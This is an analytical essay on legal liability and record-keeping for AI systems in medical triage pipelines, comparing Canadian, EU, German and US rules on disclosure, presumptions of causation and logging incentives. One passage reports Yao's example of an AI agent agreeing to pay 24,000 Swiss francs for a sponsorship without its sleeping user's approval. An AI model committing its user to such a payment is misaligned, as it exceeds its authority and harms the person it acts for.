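Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022, would have required firms responsible for high-impact AI systems to assess the systems' risks and keep general records of how they did so. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, favoured a lighter approach than the bill. No general federal AI statute has taken effect since, so a Canadian family seeking records has to rely on older rules about medical devices, health records and lawsuits.

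Health Canada, which licenses medical devices, published guidance on machine-learning devices in February 2025. It expects a manufacturer to describe its training and test data, report how well the device works for different groups of patients, and explain how it will monitor the device after sale. A manufacturer can also seek advance approval for planned changes to its model. These documents could help the invented family prove what a careful vendor would have checked, but they wouldn't contain the patient's score. Binding regulations also require manufacturers to keep complaint and distribution records and to report deaths and serious injuries, and hospitals have had to report serious device incidents since 2019. But someone has to suspect the device before anyone files a report, and a low ranking doesn't look unusual at the time.

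Provincial law does more to record who looked at a patient's file. Alberta requires logs of access to its shared electronic health record, including the user, the user's role, the time and the action. In 2020, Ontario passed a law requiring a log of every time an electronic health record is viewed or changed, but left the starting date to the government. Legislators wanted to catch staff who snoop, but such logs would also help the family in the invented case. They could show when the radiologist opened the scan and, if the assistant had its own account, which records it opened.

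Patients can see their own charts without suing anyone. The Supreme Court of Canada recognised that right in *McInerney v. MacDonald* in 1992, and provincial statutes now govern it. Ontario hospitals must keep charts for at least ten years. The invented patient's chart would hold the radiologist's report and perhaps the assistant's summary. It might also hold the triage score, depending on how the hospital had set up its systems.

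Quebec has the nearest Canadian equivalent to Article 86. Since September 2023, businesses there must, on request, tell people the reasons and main factors behind a decision based exclusively on automated processing. A hospital could argue, as it could in Europe, that this duty doesn't apply because a radiologist made the decision.

### Obtaining records through a lawsuit

A family that sues gains a much stronger tool in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over the relevant documents it holds, including those that hurt its case. In Ontario, a representative of each company must then answer questions under oath. American federal courts work in much the same way. Both countries limit discovery to what is proportionate, so a judge might order the vendor to produce its test results but not its whole training set. Ontario families may lose some of these rights, because in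 2025 a working group reviewing the province's civil rules proposed ending questioning under oath before trial and narrowing the documents that each side must volunteer.

Much of Europe allows less disclosure. In Germany, for example, a party normally has to identify the document it wants, and parties have no general duty to turn over unfavourable documents. The EU's new product liability rules will give courts wider powers to order disclosure.

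Companies often object that the records contain trade secrets. Canadian and American judges don't treat commercial secrecy as a complete defence, but they often restrict who may read the documents. A vendor might let the family's expert inspect its source code only on a computer that it supplies. That protects the vendor without doing much harm to the family's case, provided the expert can also run the tool. Limits on how the documents can be used are harder on other patients. In Ontario, a party who receives documents in discovery generally can't use them for any other purpose unless they are disclosed in court, so if the case settles, the next family has to start again.

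Ontario also lets a hospital committee review a serious incident in confidence, and the family can't obtain the committee's deliberations for a lawsuit. The facts of the incident aren't secret, but an internal analysis of why the assistant lost the booking might be.

A party that refuses to hand over records risks court sanctions. In Florida, a family suing Tesla over the death of a 19-year-old asked a state court for sanctions that would end the case in its favour, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. The family alleged that Tesla repeatedly withheld records of tests on the underside of its cars. Judges rarely grant such sanctions. When a party loses electronic records, American federal judges can tell a jury to assume the records were unfavourable to that party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. The Canadian rule in *SS&C* is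 similar.

Records are harder to get from firms outside the lawsuit. If the invented family sued only the hospital and the radiologist, it would need a judge's permission to get the vendor's documents, and would have to show that they mattered and that a trial without them would be unfair. An Ontario judge can't directly compel a model firm in California. The judge can send a formal request to an American court, or the family can apply to one itself under a federal statute that allows American courts to order evidence for use in foreign cases. Both routes take time and money, and the firm has no reason to preserve logs for a lawsuit it hasn't heard of. As soon as a family suspects an error, it should therefore write to every firm in the pipeline asking it to keep its logs, although the family may not know who the firms are until the hospital tells it.

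### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. She died and he was badly hurt.

Her family and Angulo sued Tesla and asked for the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash. Tesla said it couldn't find it. The plaintiffs hired a hacker, who recovered the data from the car's computer. The car had also sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing the evidence. Tesla replied that it had made a mistake and hadn't thought the data was there. At trial, the plaintiffs used the data to reconstruct what the car's cameras and software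 had registered, and argued that the system had failed to warn McGee about what lay ahead.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). The two compensatory sums are Tesla's third of a total loss of about $129 million. Florida divides damages by fault, so the plaintiffs couldn't collect McGee's share from Tesla. They could have collected it under the joint liability that Canadian courts impose in such cases.

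Nobody can say how much the recovered data influenced the jury. The plaintiffs also relied on Tesla's marketing, and their lead lawyer said the name Autopilot showed the company was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. But without the data, the jury would have had to choose between experts' guesses about what the software had detected.

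Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending in the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief in July asking the court to set the verdict aside. On the same day, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked it to overturn the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Three times Tesla's share of that award would be about $128 million.

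The plaintiffs had an advantage that the family in the invented case would lack, because the crashed car still existed and held its own copy of the data. If a triage tool runs on the vendor's servers and the vendor says its log is lost, the family has no device from which a hacker could recover the data. Tesla had also built the car, written the software and run the servers, so the plaintiffs could seek the whole record from one company.

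### What nobody has to record

The table compares what an expert would need in order to find the failed step with what the law requires. The AI Act column shows the law as it will stand after the postponed duties begin.

| What the expert needs | EU AI Act | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| The input and output of each component for this patient | No minimum, except for remote biometric identification | The chart holds the scan and the report, but the score only if the hospital saved it there |
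| The software version and settings on the day | No minimum | No general duty to record them for each patient |
| Who viewed the scan or changed its place in the queue | No minimum, except for remote biometric identification | Access logs in some provinces |
| The messages between different firms' systems, with a shared case number | Not required | Not required |
| The source of any randomness | Not required | Not required |
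| Records that survive until someone discovers the harm | At least six months for logs | At least ten years for hospital charts in Ontario, but no general period for vendors' logs |

Mahale sorts records into levels. A provider at the lowest level logs whatever it chooses, which is all the AI Act requires for most systems. Records at the next level let someone put the steps behind a decision in order, and most commercial monitoring software already produces them. Records at the level above that allow a replay, which no provision of the Act requires.

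Cost explains only part of this, because many of Mahale's requirements are cheap bookkeeping, such as declaring which tools are safe to run again. The most expensive requirement is storing the probabilities from which a language model drew each word. Without them, the estimates are less precise, but a replay is still possible. These costs are Mahale's own estimates.

The shared case number is harder to arrange, because no single firm can provide it. Only the hospital deals with all the other parties, except perhaps the model firm, so it is in the best position to require one in its contracts. It also has the most to gain, since families will usually sue it first and it will need the records to pass the cost on.

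Negligence law could fill some of the gap without a new statute. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that the standard of care for developers of AI agents should include keeping logs detailed enough for a court to find where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. The log should show whether the agent asked him to approve that commitment and, in the invented case, whether the assistant asked anyone to confirm that no follow-up was necessary.

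A court that adopted Yao's standard could find the assistant's maker careless for keeping no log. The family would then have shown the breach of duty that courts usually require before drawing an adverse inference. Unlike a duty to preserve evidence for a likely lawsuit, the standard would also give firms a reason to record each decision before anyone was hurt.

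## What changes when the law presumes causation?

A Canadian judge could find the assistant's maker careless for keeping no log and still decline to infer anything from its absence. Under a rebuttable presumption, however, once the claimant has proved certain facts, the court must accept a further fact unless the other side disproves it.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products contains several of these presumptions. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that firms place on the EU market from 9 December 2026. A correction made that date one day earlier than in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Suppose the invented case happened in an EU country and involved AI products that first went on sale there after the start date.

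### A defect instead of a fault

The family would not have to show that the vendor was careless, because the maker of a defective product is liable however careful it was. They would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public can rightly expect or the law requires. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the hospital's computers or the vendor's servers, and the directive treats the providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

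One missed cancer presumably wouldn't prove a defect, since nobody can expect a tool to catch them all. A court must weigh all the circumstances. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, failing to do so counts against it. But the family would need to show more than that a rival tool misses fewer cancers, because the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make this one defective.

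Courts can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this reasoning in 2015 for pacemakers and implantable defibrillators from a group with an unusually high failure rate, according to Mondaq's *Defective by design*. All copies of a program version are identical, so proof that a version is defective could help every patient whose scan it ranked.

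If the flaw lay in the general model, the model firm is liable as the maker of a defective component, and the vendor is liable too because it built the component into its product. The family could sue the vendor alone and collect the whole award without finding out whether the model or the vendor's adaptation was at fault. Firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and no contract among them can reduce what the patient recovers. If volunteers released the model as free, open-source software outside any business, they are exempt, but the vendor is still liable for the defect.

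These rules don't cover the whole AI pipeline. The assistant is a separate product, so the family would have to prove that it was defective and that its defect caused the death. The radiologist and the hospital provide services, which each country's ordinary law still governs. If the radiologist was also careless, the vendor still owes the family the full amount. But the vendor can argue, as it could in Canada, that the defect made no difference because the radiologist would have missed the cancer anyway.

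### The duty to disclose

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can restrict who sees trade secrets. They can also make the defendant present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which may mean compiling a new document. For example, the vendor might have to produce a timeline of what its tool did with the invented patient's scan instead of raw data.

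Denmark's draft law expressly allows courts to order a party to compile new documents, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Finland's draft would let a court decide only how a party presents existing evidence, and would rule out fines for refusing.

The family must in turn disclose relevant evidence if the vendor shows that it needs that evidence to answer the claim. If the family sued only the vendor, the directive wouldn't help the family obtain the assistant's messages or the hospital's queue records, because national law governs disclosure by third parties.

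### What the court must presume

Article 10 begins by leaving the burden of proof on the claimant, then lists the exceptions. The defendant can rebut every one of them.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court must presume |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
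| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with the defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

When a vendor withholds its test results, the law therefore presumes that its product was defective, but the family must still connect the defect to the death. That is hard when nobody has described the defect. The tool might overlook small tumours or misread scans from one brand of scanner, and only some defects would explain this patient's ranking. It would be sensible to presume whatever plausible defect the family alleged, though the directive doesn't settle this.

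A vendor that kept no records may escape this presumption, because the duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. Recital 46, one of the numbered paragraphs explaining the directive's purpose, partly closes this gap by treating a product that lacks the means of logging required by law as breaking a safety rule. But the AI Act's logging duty for medical devices doesn't start until August 2028, requires little, and may never apply to them directly. For now, a missing log in the invented case would probably not trigger a presumption.

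The presumption about typical harm is more promising for the family. Death from cancer is consistent with a tool that misses cancers, which is all the article requires. Recital 47 is stricter, because it describes harm that the defect typically causes, judged mainly from similar cases. In cases like the invented one, 58 of the 88 patients would have died even with prompt treatment. A judge could presume causation under the article's wording but probably would not under the recital's.

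The rule for excessively difficult cases is the one lawmakers wrote with AI in mind. Under Recital 48, the claimant must argue that the difficulty exists but need not prove it. The recital lists several sources of difficulty, including machine learning, innovative medical devices, and a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining an AI system's inner workings. It also lists the link between a medicine and a disease, so purely medical uncertainty can qualify. In *Clements*, McLachlin refused to let scientific uncertainty excuse a plaintiff from the ordinary test, but EU lawmakers have accepted it as a reason to relax their own test.

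### Can a 34% cause be "likely"?

The directive doesn't define "likely". In ordinary speech, a 34% chance isn't likely, and the invented patient's cancer was about twice as likely to have been fatal anyway as not. The test in Article 10 is also whether it is likely "that there is a causal link", which seems to mean a probability above 50%.

There is a reasonable argument for a lower figure. Recital 48 relaxes the usual standard of proof, and in Ireland, an EU member with a common-law system, the usual standard is the balance of probabilities. If "likely" meant more than 50%, an Irish claimant who met the test would already have proved causation without the presumption. The recital also refers to "a likely cause" rather than "the likely cause". A disease can have several likely causes, and a doctor might reasonably include one with a 34% probability.

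The argument matters less than it seems, because the vendor can rebut with the same statistics. On those figures, the chance that the cancer would have killed the patient anyway is between 52% and 66%. In Ireland that would presumably be enough to disprove causation, and the family would receive nothing. German courts ordinarily require near certainty before they treat a fact as proven, and they would probably hold a vendor trying to disprove causation to the same standard. A 66% chance falls well short of that. If a German judge accepted the remaining 34% as likely, the family could recover the full $1,000,000 on the same figures that would defeat its claim in Ireland.

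The presumption can still decide an Irish case when the statistics are inconclusive. If prompt treatment saved 55% of patients like the invented patient, the chance that the delay caused the death would lie between 49% and 63%. A Canadian family that could not narrow this range would lose. In Ireland, the vendor would have to rebut the presumption by showing that the true figure lay at the very bottom of the range. To do so, its expert would probably argue that prompt treatment almost never kills a patient who would otherwise survive.

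The reasoning so far assumes that the defect certainly caused the low ranking. On the error rates supposed earlier, the chance that it did is only 60%, treating the vendor's careless misses as the ones a defect caused. The directive's presumption covers every step from the defect to the harm, so a judge should consider the combined chance of about 20%, which is hard to call likely in any country. If prompt treatment saved 90% of patients, the combined chance would be 53%. That would be just enough for a family in Canada to win if it could prove carelessness, but a family in Germany would fail on the ordinary standard of proof. The presumption therefore adds most in countries that usually demand the strongest proof.

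No court has yet interpreted the word, and the Court of Justice will probably have to.

### What the directive leaves out

People can claim compensation under the directive for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. A purely financial loss doesn't count, nor does discrimination or a breach of privacy on its own. If an AI pipeline wrongly refused someone a mortgage, the applicant would have no claim under the directive, even if a log clearly showed which component had failed.

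Each member state also has to write a directive into its own law before people can use it. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three of the 27 member states as finished, namely Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), bringing the total to at least four. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late, according to the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026). Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

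If a country misses the deadline for putting a directive into national law, patients there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and patients may be able to sue the government for the delay.

National versions of the directive won't be identical, although it is supposed to prevent countries from being stricter or more lenient. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden describe "excessive difficulties" in less demanding terms, which could make the presumption easier to use there.

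### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, which are still the only way to sue a careless hospital or recover many financial losses. The *EU AI Liability Directive* dealt only with the burden of proof in such claims. A court would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if the claimant proved the fault, showed that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and proved that the output led to the damage.

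This would have closed a different gap from the one the product directive addresses. If the invented family had proved that the vendor was careless, the court could have presumed that the carelessness caused the low ranking, raising the 60% to 100%. The family would still have had to prove that the low ranking caused the death, so its overall figure would have risen only from 20% to 34%.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the parties that support the Commission's president disagreed in the European Parliament over whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens wanted AI firms to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That doesn't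 address compensation, because the Act lets regulators fine firms but gives an injured person no right to damages. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian socialist Brando Benifei discussed with Jahangir (2026) the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along a chain of AI firms.

### How German law treats careless doctors

German law already presumes causation against some doctors. Section 630h of the Civil Code, in force since 2013, codified the rules that judges had developed over decades of malpractice cases.

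If the patient's file contains no note of an essential step, or the hospital didn't keep the file for the required ten years, the court must presume that the doctor never took the step. In the invented case, if the file didn't show that anyone told the patient about a recommended repeat scan, that would count as evidence that nobody did. The presumption helps to prove fault, but it doesn't establish what caused the death.

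The rule on gross errors covers causation itself. A gross error is a clear breach of established medical rules that, viewed objectively, a doctor must never commit. If the error could cause the kind of injury that followed, the court must presume that it did, unless the doctor proves that it did not. German judges withhold the presumption only when a causal link is extremely unlikely.

A 34% chance is far from extremely unlikely, so if the radiologist's mistake was gross, the family in the invented case would probably recover the whole $1,000,000 under German law, even though the patient would probably have died anyway. The same family would receive nothing in Canada. German law decides such a case by how bad the mistake was. That is fair to the patient of a reckless doctor, but the seriousness of a mistake is not evidence of whether a tumour was curable.

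The presumption can also arise from an ordinary error. It applies if a doctor carelessly failed to order a test, the test would probably have revealed something that called for treatment, and leaving that result untreated would have been a gross error. In Germany, Marc Émond's doctors would probably have had to prove that he would have died anyway, and Cathie St-Germain might well have won.

Section 630h applies to whoever treats the patient, so it doesn't reach the vendor. But in 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to a home emergency-call service whose staff had badly mishandled a call from a man who turned out to have had a stroke. The service existed to protect its customers' lives and health. A lawyer could argue that a cancer-triage tool has the same purpose, although its vendor, unlike the call service, has no contract with the patient.

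### Vaccines and the clock

Courts have long struggled with cases in which a patient falls ill soon after a vaccination and nobody can say whether the vaccine was responsible. In *W v. Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a Frenchman developed symptoms of multiple sclerosis about a month after his last hepatitis B injection. He had been healthy, and none of his relatives had the disease. Medical research had neither established a link with the vaccine nor ruled one out.

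The Court of Justice held that a national judge may find causation from evidence that is serious, specific and consistent, even without scientific consensus. Mondaq's article describes the ruling as a precursor of the new directive's presumptions. But the court also held that national law can't treat certain facts, such as the timing and the lack of a family history of the disease, as always proving the cause, because that would shift the burden of proof that the 1985 directive placed on the patient. France's highest civil court later upheld the rejection of W's claim. Most large studies have found no link between the vaccine and the disease.

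The United States presumes causation by statute for some vaccine injuries, which the EU court wouldn't let national law do. Under a 1986 act, the Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which each injury must begin. If a patient's injury matches the Table, the patient doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The Table has included a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, between 3 and 42 days after a flu vaccine. The government can defeat the claim by proving another cause, but not by arguing that the cause is unknown.

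The strength of such a presumption depends on how often the illness appears in that period anyway. Severe allergic reactions are so rare in any given four hours that the vaccine is nearly always the cause. Guillain-Barré syndrome affects one or two people in 100,000 each year, or about one or two per million in 40 days. Epidemiologists estimate that flu vaccination adds one or two cases per million doses. By the formula for the probability of causation, the vaccine therefore causes roughly 30% to 65% of the cases the Table covers. American lawmakers have accepted a presumption where causation is about as uncertain as in the invented case.

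Timing wouldn't help the hypothetical family, though. A cancer death after a delayed diagnosis looks the same as one that prompt treatment would not have prevented, and may come at the same time. An "AI injury table" would work better for errors with quick and distinctive effects, such as an overdose delivered by an insulin system.

Patients whose injuries aren't on the Table can still claim, but must prove causation on the balance of probabilities. About 60% of awards have come from settlements in which the health department had not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The programme's payouts of more than $5 billion show only that claimants met the conditions for payment or that the government chose to settle, but people who oppose vaccination often cite the total as proof of harm. A vendor that settles a claim under the new directive can expect people to treat the settlement as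 proof that its system caused the harm.

These awards come from a tax of 75 cents on each vaccine dose for each disease it prevents, not from the vaccine's maker, so everyone who buys vaccines shares the cost of a mistaken award. Under the EU directive, one firm or its insurer bears that cost.

### Paying for harm that a firm did not cause

That is the main objection to presumptions, and the errors can be large, as the invented figures illustrate. Suppose a court presumed causation for all 88 patients who died after late treatment, the vendor couldn't rebut the presumption, and the delay never saved anyone. The vendor would pay $88 million, although the delay killed only 30 of the patients. The average error would be $659,000 per family, compared with $341,000 under Canada's all-or-nothing rule and $436,000 under the lost-chance rule. If the defect also explained only 60% of the low rankings,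 the vendor would pay nearly five times the value of the harm it caused.

Covington's lawyers, writing on Inside Privacy, expect the directive to bring more claims, partly because of its presumptions. Official guidance on what counts as likely would help both patients and firms, since neither can estimate what a claim is worth without it.

The usual reply is that the firms can rebut the presumption. This is persuasive for the ranking, because the vendor is best able to replay the case and might show that any competent product would have ranked the scan low. A firm that loses because it won't produce such evidence has little reason to complain. The directive also lets a firm avoid liability if the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though Finland's draft leaves out this defence. The defence shouldn't protect a vendor merely because its model is opaque,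 since testing the tool on enough scans might have revealed that it missed too many cancers.

Being able to rebut the presumption helps the vendor much less when the dispute is over whether the cancer was curable, because the vendor knows no more about that than the family does. An oncologist might work back from a later scan to the tumour's earlier state, as the defence expert did in *Tripp v. Ross*, but if no such scan exists, the vendor has only the survival rates. If the law then requires the vendor to disprove causation to near certainty, the vendor has to pay because nobody can know whether the cancer was curable.

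Supporters of presumptions can answer that somebody has to bear that uncertainty, and that at present it is always the patient, who had no part in choosing the tool. This is a good reason to make a firm pay something, but a weaker reason to make it pay the full $1,000,000 on a 34% chance, when a proportionate award would spread the error between the firm and the patient. But under the directive's presumptions, a judge who thinks the case deserves a third of the damages must award all or nothing, depending on whether "likely" has been proved.

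## Would shifting the burden of proof make companies keep better records?

A presumption that makes a firm pay for harm it didn't cause may still be worth having if it makes firms behave better beforehand. Economists usually judge a liability rule by whether careless parties expect to pay about the full cost of the harm their carelessness does to others. Shavell (1985), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, applied that test to the all-or-nothing rule on causation. In his model, the rule can distort behaviour when the probability that a party caused the harm is consistently above or consistently below 50%.

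A careless hospital delays treatment for 100 patients like the one in the invented case, and 88 of them die. If prompt treatment saves 42% of such patients, the delay adds 30 deaths, a loss of $30 million. The hospital pays nothing, because the probability that the delay caused any given death is only 34%. If prompt treatment saves 62%, the delay adds 50 deaths, the probability rises to 57%, and the hospital pays for all 88. Under proportional liability, each family receives the full value multiplied by the probability of causation, so the hospital pays $30 million in the first case and $50 million in the second, which is the harm it caused.

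If the hospital could prevent these delays for $10 million and the survival rate were 42%, doing so would save 30 lives but wouldn't reduce the damages it pays. If the rate were 62%, the hospital would have reason to spend up to $88 million to prevent $50 million of harm. This overcharge is usually the smaller problem, because a hospital that takes reasonable care isn't negligent and pays no damages. It matters more when nobody can predict what a court will consider reasonable, or when taking care is no defence, as under the EU's product rules.

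A hospital that treats equal numbers of patients with each kind of cancer would pay $88 million for $80 million of harm, so its total bill would be about right. But it could save money by focusing its care on patients whose cancers are easier to cure.

### A vendor with 100 claims

Proportional liability makes a firm pay the right amount for a delay only if the court can find out who caused it, and a firm that keeps no logs can make that impossible. In another invented example, 100 families each sue the maker of a triage tool for $1,000,000. Every patient would have lived with prompt treatment, so the only question is whether the tool caused the delay. It did in 40 cases, and other parts of the pipeline did in the other 60. Without the maker's logs, nobody can tell which cases are which.

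| Rule | Vendor keeps no logs | Vendor keeps accurate logs | Vendor's logs are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families must prove that the tool caused the delay | $0 | $40 million | $46 million |
| Missing logs trigger a rebuttable presumption that it did | $100 million | $40 million | $46 million |
| The vendor is liable and cannot rebut | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

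If families must prove causation, the law gives a vendor no encouragement to keep accurate logs. A vendor that keeps them gives 40 families the proof they need, and it would have saved $40 million by recording nothing. Real vendors have other reasons to keep logs, since their engineers use them to fix faults and their customers may insist on them. Even without logs, a judge might infer causation from modest evidence, as in *Snell*.

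A rebuttable presumption makes logs worth $60 million to the vendor, because it can use them to clear itself in 60 cases. If the vendor can't rebut the presumption, logs are worth nothing to it in court. It still has a reason to take care, since a tool without faults would have avoided 40 of the claims, but no reason to preserve evidence about any particular patient.

Logs that are right 70% of the time identify 28 of the 40 deaths that the tool caused and wrongly attribute 18 of the other 60 to it. That makes 46 awards, and 12 families who should have won get nothing. The vendor would pay $50 million with logs no better than a coin toss and $40 million with perfect ones. So under the presumption, keeping any log that a court will accept saves the vendor $50 million, and making it accurate saves only $10 million more.

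Judges could strengthen that incentive by setting a higher standard for accepting a log as a rebuttal. Of the 54 cases in which the 70% logs clear the vendor, the tool caused 12, or 22%. A court that requires near certainty, as German courts do, would refuse to clear the vendor on the basis of those logs, and the vendor would pay $100 million until they improved. But if no log could satisfy the court, the vendor would be no better off than under liability it can't rebut, and would stop trying to improve its logs. Without a replay, 70% may be optimistic, because AI investigators that read records of natural failures miss the decisive step about half the time or more.

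The presumption would also fail if the vendor could rebut it with averages. Suppose tests show that the tool causes about 40 delays in every 100 cases of this kind. The vendor could then argue in each case that there is a 60% chance its tool was not the cause, win all 100 on the balance of probabilities, and never keep a log. The rule therefore has to require the vendor to produce evidence of what the tool did with the particular patient's scan.

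The amounts the vendor would pay change again for patients who might have died anyway. If all 100 patients had the invented patient's cancer, a Canadian court could presume that the tool caused every delay, but the families would still lose because there is only a 34% chance that the delay caused the death. The vendor would pay nothing with or without logs. If the court instead awarded 34% of each loss, the vendor would pay about $34 million without logs and about $14 million with accurate ones, which is roughly the harm it did. For cancers with poor survival rates, a presumption about the missing log therefore encourages record-keeping only if the court also awards damages without proof that the delay caused the death.

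### When silence counts against a vendor

Economists first worked out what to infer from silence by studying sellers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each modelled a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to a buyer who doesn't. Suppose product scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If no seller reveals a score, buyers will pay what a product scoring 50 is worth, so every seller with a better product gains by proving it. The remaining products then average 25, so sellers with scores between 25 and 50 gain by proving theirs too. This continues until only the worst products have undisclosed scores. Buyers who understand this process can assume the worst of a silent seller, so sellers disclose without a law requiring it.

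A judge can reason the same way about a vendor that withholds a log, if the judge knows the log exists and the vendor can't easily fake a better one.

A vendor's failure to produce a log is weaker evidence against it when it may have no log. Suppose a vendor faces 100 claims and its tool caused the harm in 40 of them. If the vendor logs half its cases at random and produces a log only when the log clears the tool, it will produce 30 logs. The tool caused the harm in 40 of the remaining 70 cases, or 57%, so a judge who knew these figures should find against the vendor whenever it produces no log. But if the vendor had logged nothing, it would produce no log in any of the 100 cases. The tool caused the harm in only 40% of those, so the same judge should find for the vendor. In this example, a missing log is strong enough evidence only if the vendor logs more than a third of its cases.

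A court can ordinarily infer that logs a vendor hides would hurt its case, but it can't do so if the vendor never kept any. When a firm avoids learning or recording something because the knowledge could be used against it, economists sometimes call this strategic ignorance. Only a legal rule can count the missing records against such a vendor, and lawmakers would have to justify the rule by its effect on behaviour.

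In a pipeline, each firm may also have a stronger reason to keep logs once the other firms do. If the hospital and the assistant's maker both have logs that clear them, the court will turn to the vendor that has none.

### Who should have to bring the evidence?

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, examine the cost of lawsuits. They define the "burden of proof" as the task of producing evidence, and they assume in their model that both sides know what the evidence shows and can present it. The party with the burden presents the evidence only when it is favourable, and the other party never needs to present any. A court that wants to keep costs down should consider how often each side would have to present evidence and how much that would cost.

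Suppose 100 families bring claims over the triage tool, and 40 of the claims are good. A family must spend $200,000 on an expert to reconstruct what the tool did, while the vendor can retrieve and explain its log for $20,000. If the families have the burden of proof, the 40 with good claims spend $8 million in total. If the vendor has it, clearing itself in the other 60 cases costs $1.2 million. With this mix of claims, the vendor should have the burden whenever a family's costs are more than one and a half times the vendor's.

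Courts already apply this reasoning in some cases. American taxpayers who dispute a bill in the Tax Court generally have to prove the Internal Revenue Service wrong. Hay and Spier's explanation is that taxpayers have better access to evidence about their own finances. People who save receipts in case of an audit are keeping better records because of this burden.

Hay and Spier's model doesn't show that moving the burden of proof makes anyone more careful. If the legal standard of care is efficient and evidence costs little compared with the stakes, careless defendants lose and careful ones win whoever has the burden, so defendants take the same care either way. Hay and Spier don't claim that real defendants behave like this. The result also assumes that the evidence already exists. The vendor of an AI tool decides whether it will exist, and the burden of proof directly affects that decision.

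*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) is a more direct challenge. Sanchirico finds that when the evidence concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden on the other party has the greatest effect on that conduct. On this view, families should still have to prove that a vendor tested its tool carelessly. His finding doesn't settle who should have to prove what the tool did with a particular scan, where the purpose of shifting the burden is to get the vendor to keep a log. A legislature could accept his finding by leaving the family to prove fault and shifting the burden only on the question that a log would have answered.

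### Lost evidence as a harm in itself

In *Liability Under Uncertainty* (1999), Porat and Stein argue that courts should treat missing evidence as an injury of its own, which they call evidential damage. A party that carelessly leaves someone unable to prove a claim has deprived that person of something valuable, because even an uncertain claim can settle for money. This holds whether the party shredded a document or made the facts impossible to work out in some other way. American courts that allow lawsuits over destroyed evidence have mostly required deliberate destruction, and Porat and Stein see no good reason for that limit.

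One proposal would let the judge shift the burden of proof to the careless party if it is already the defendant. It would also let the injured person recover the drop in the claim's settlement value, called evidential damage. Suppose each of 100 families would have had a 40% chance of winning $1,000,000 if the vendor had kept accurate logs, and has no chance without them. Each family's evidential damage is $400,000. The total is $40 million, which equals the harm the vendor's tool caused, whereas shifting the burden of proof would cost the vendor $100 million.

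Damages of this kind are more accurate, but they give the vendor no reason to start logging, because it pays $40 million either way. They are more useful against a firm that isn't responsible for the death. If the model firm in the invented pipeline deleted the only trace of what its model did, the family could claim the lost value of its case from that firm, even though there would be no burden to shift.

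Porat and Stein's idea would also suit a missing log better than *Snell* and *Goodwin* do. It requires only that the log's absence harmed the claim and that the vendor had a duty to keep it.

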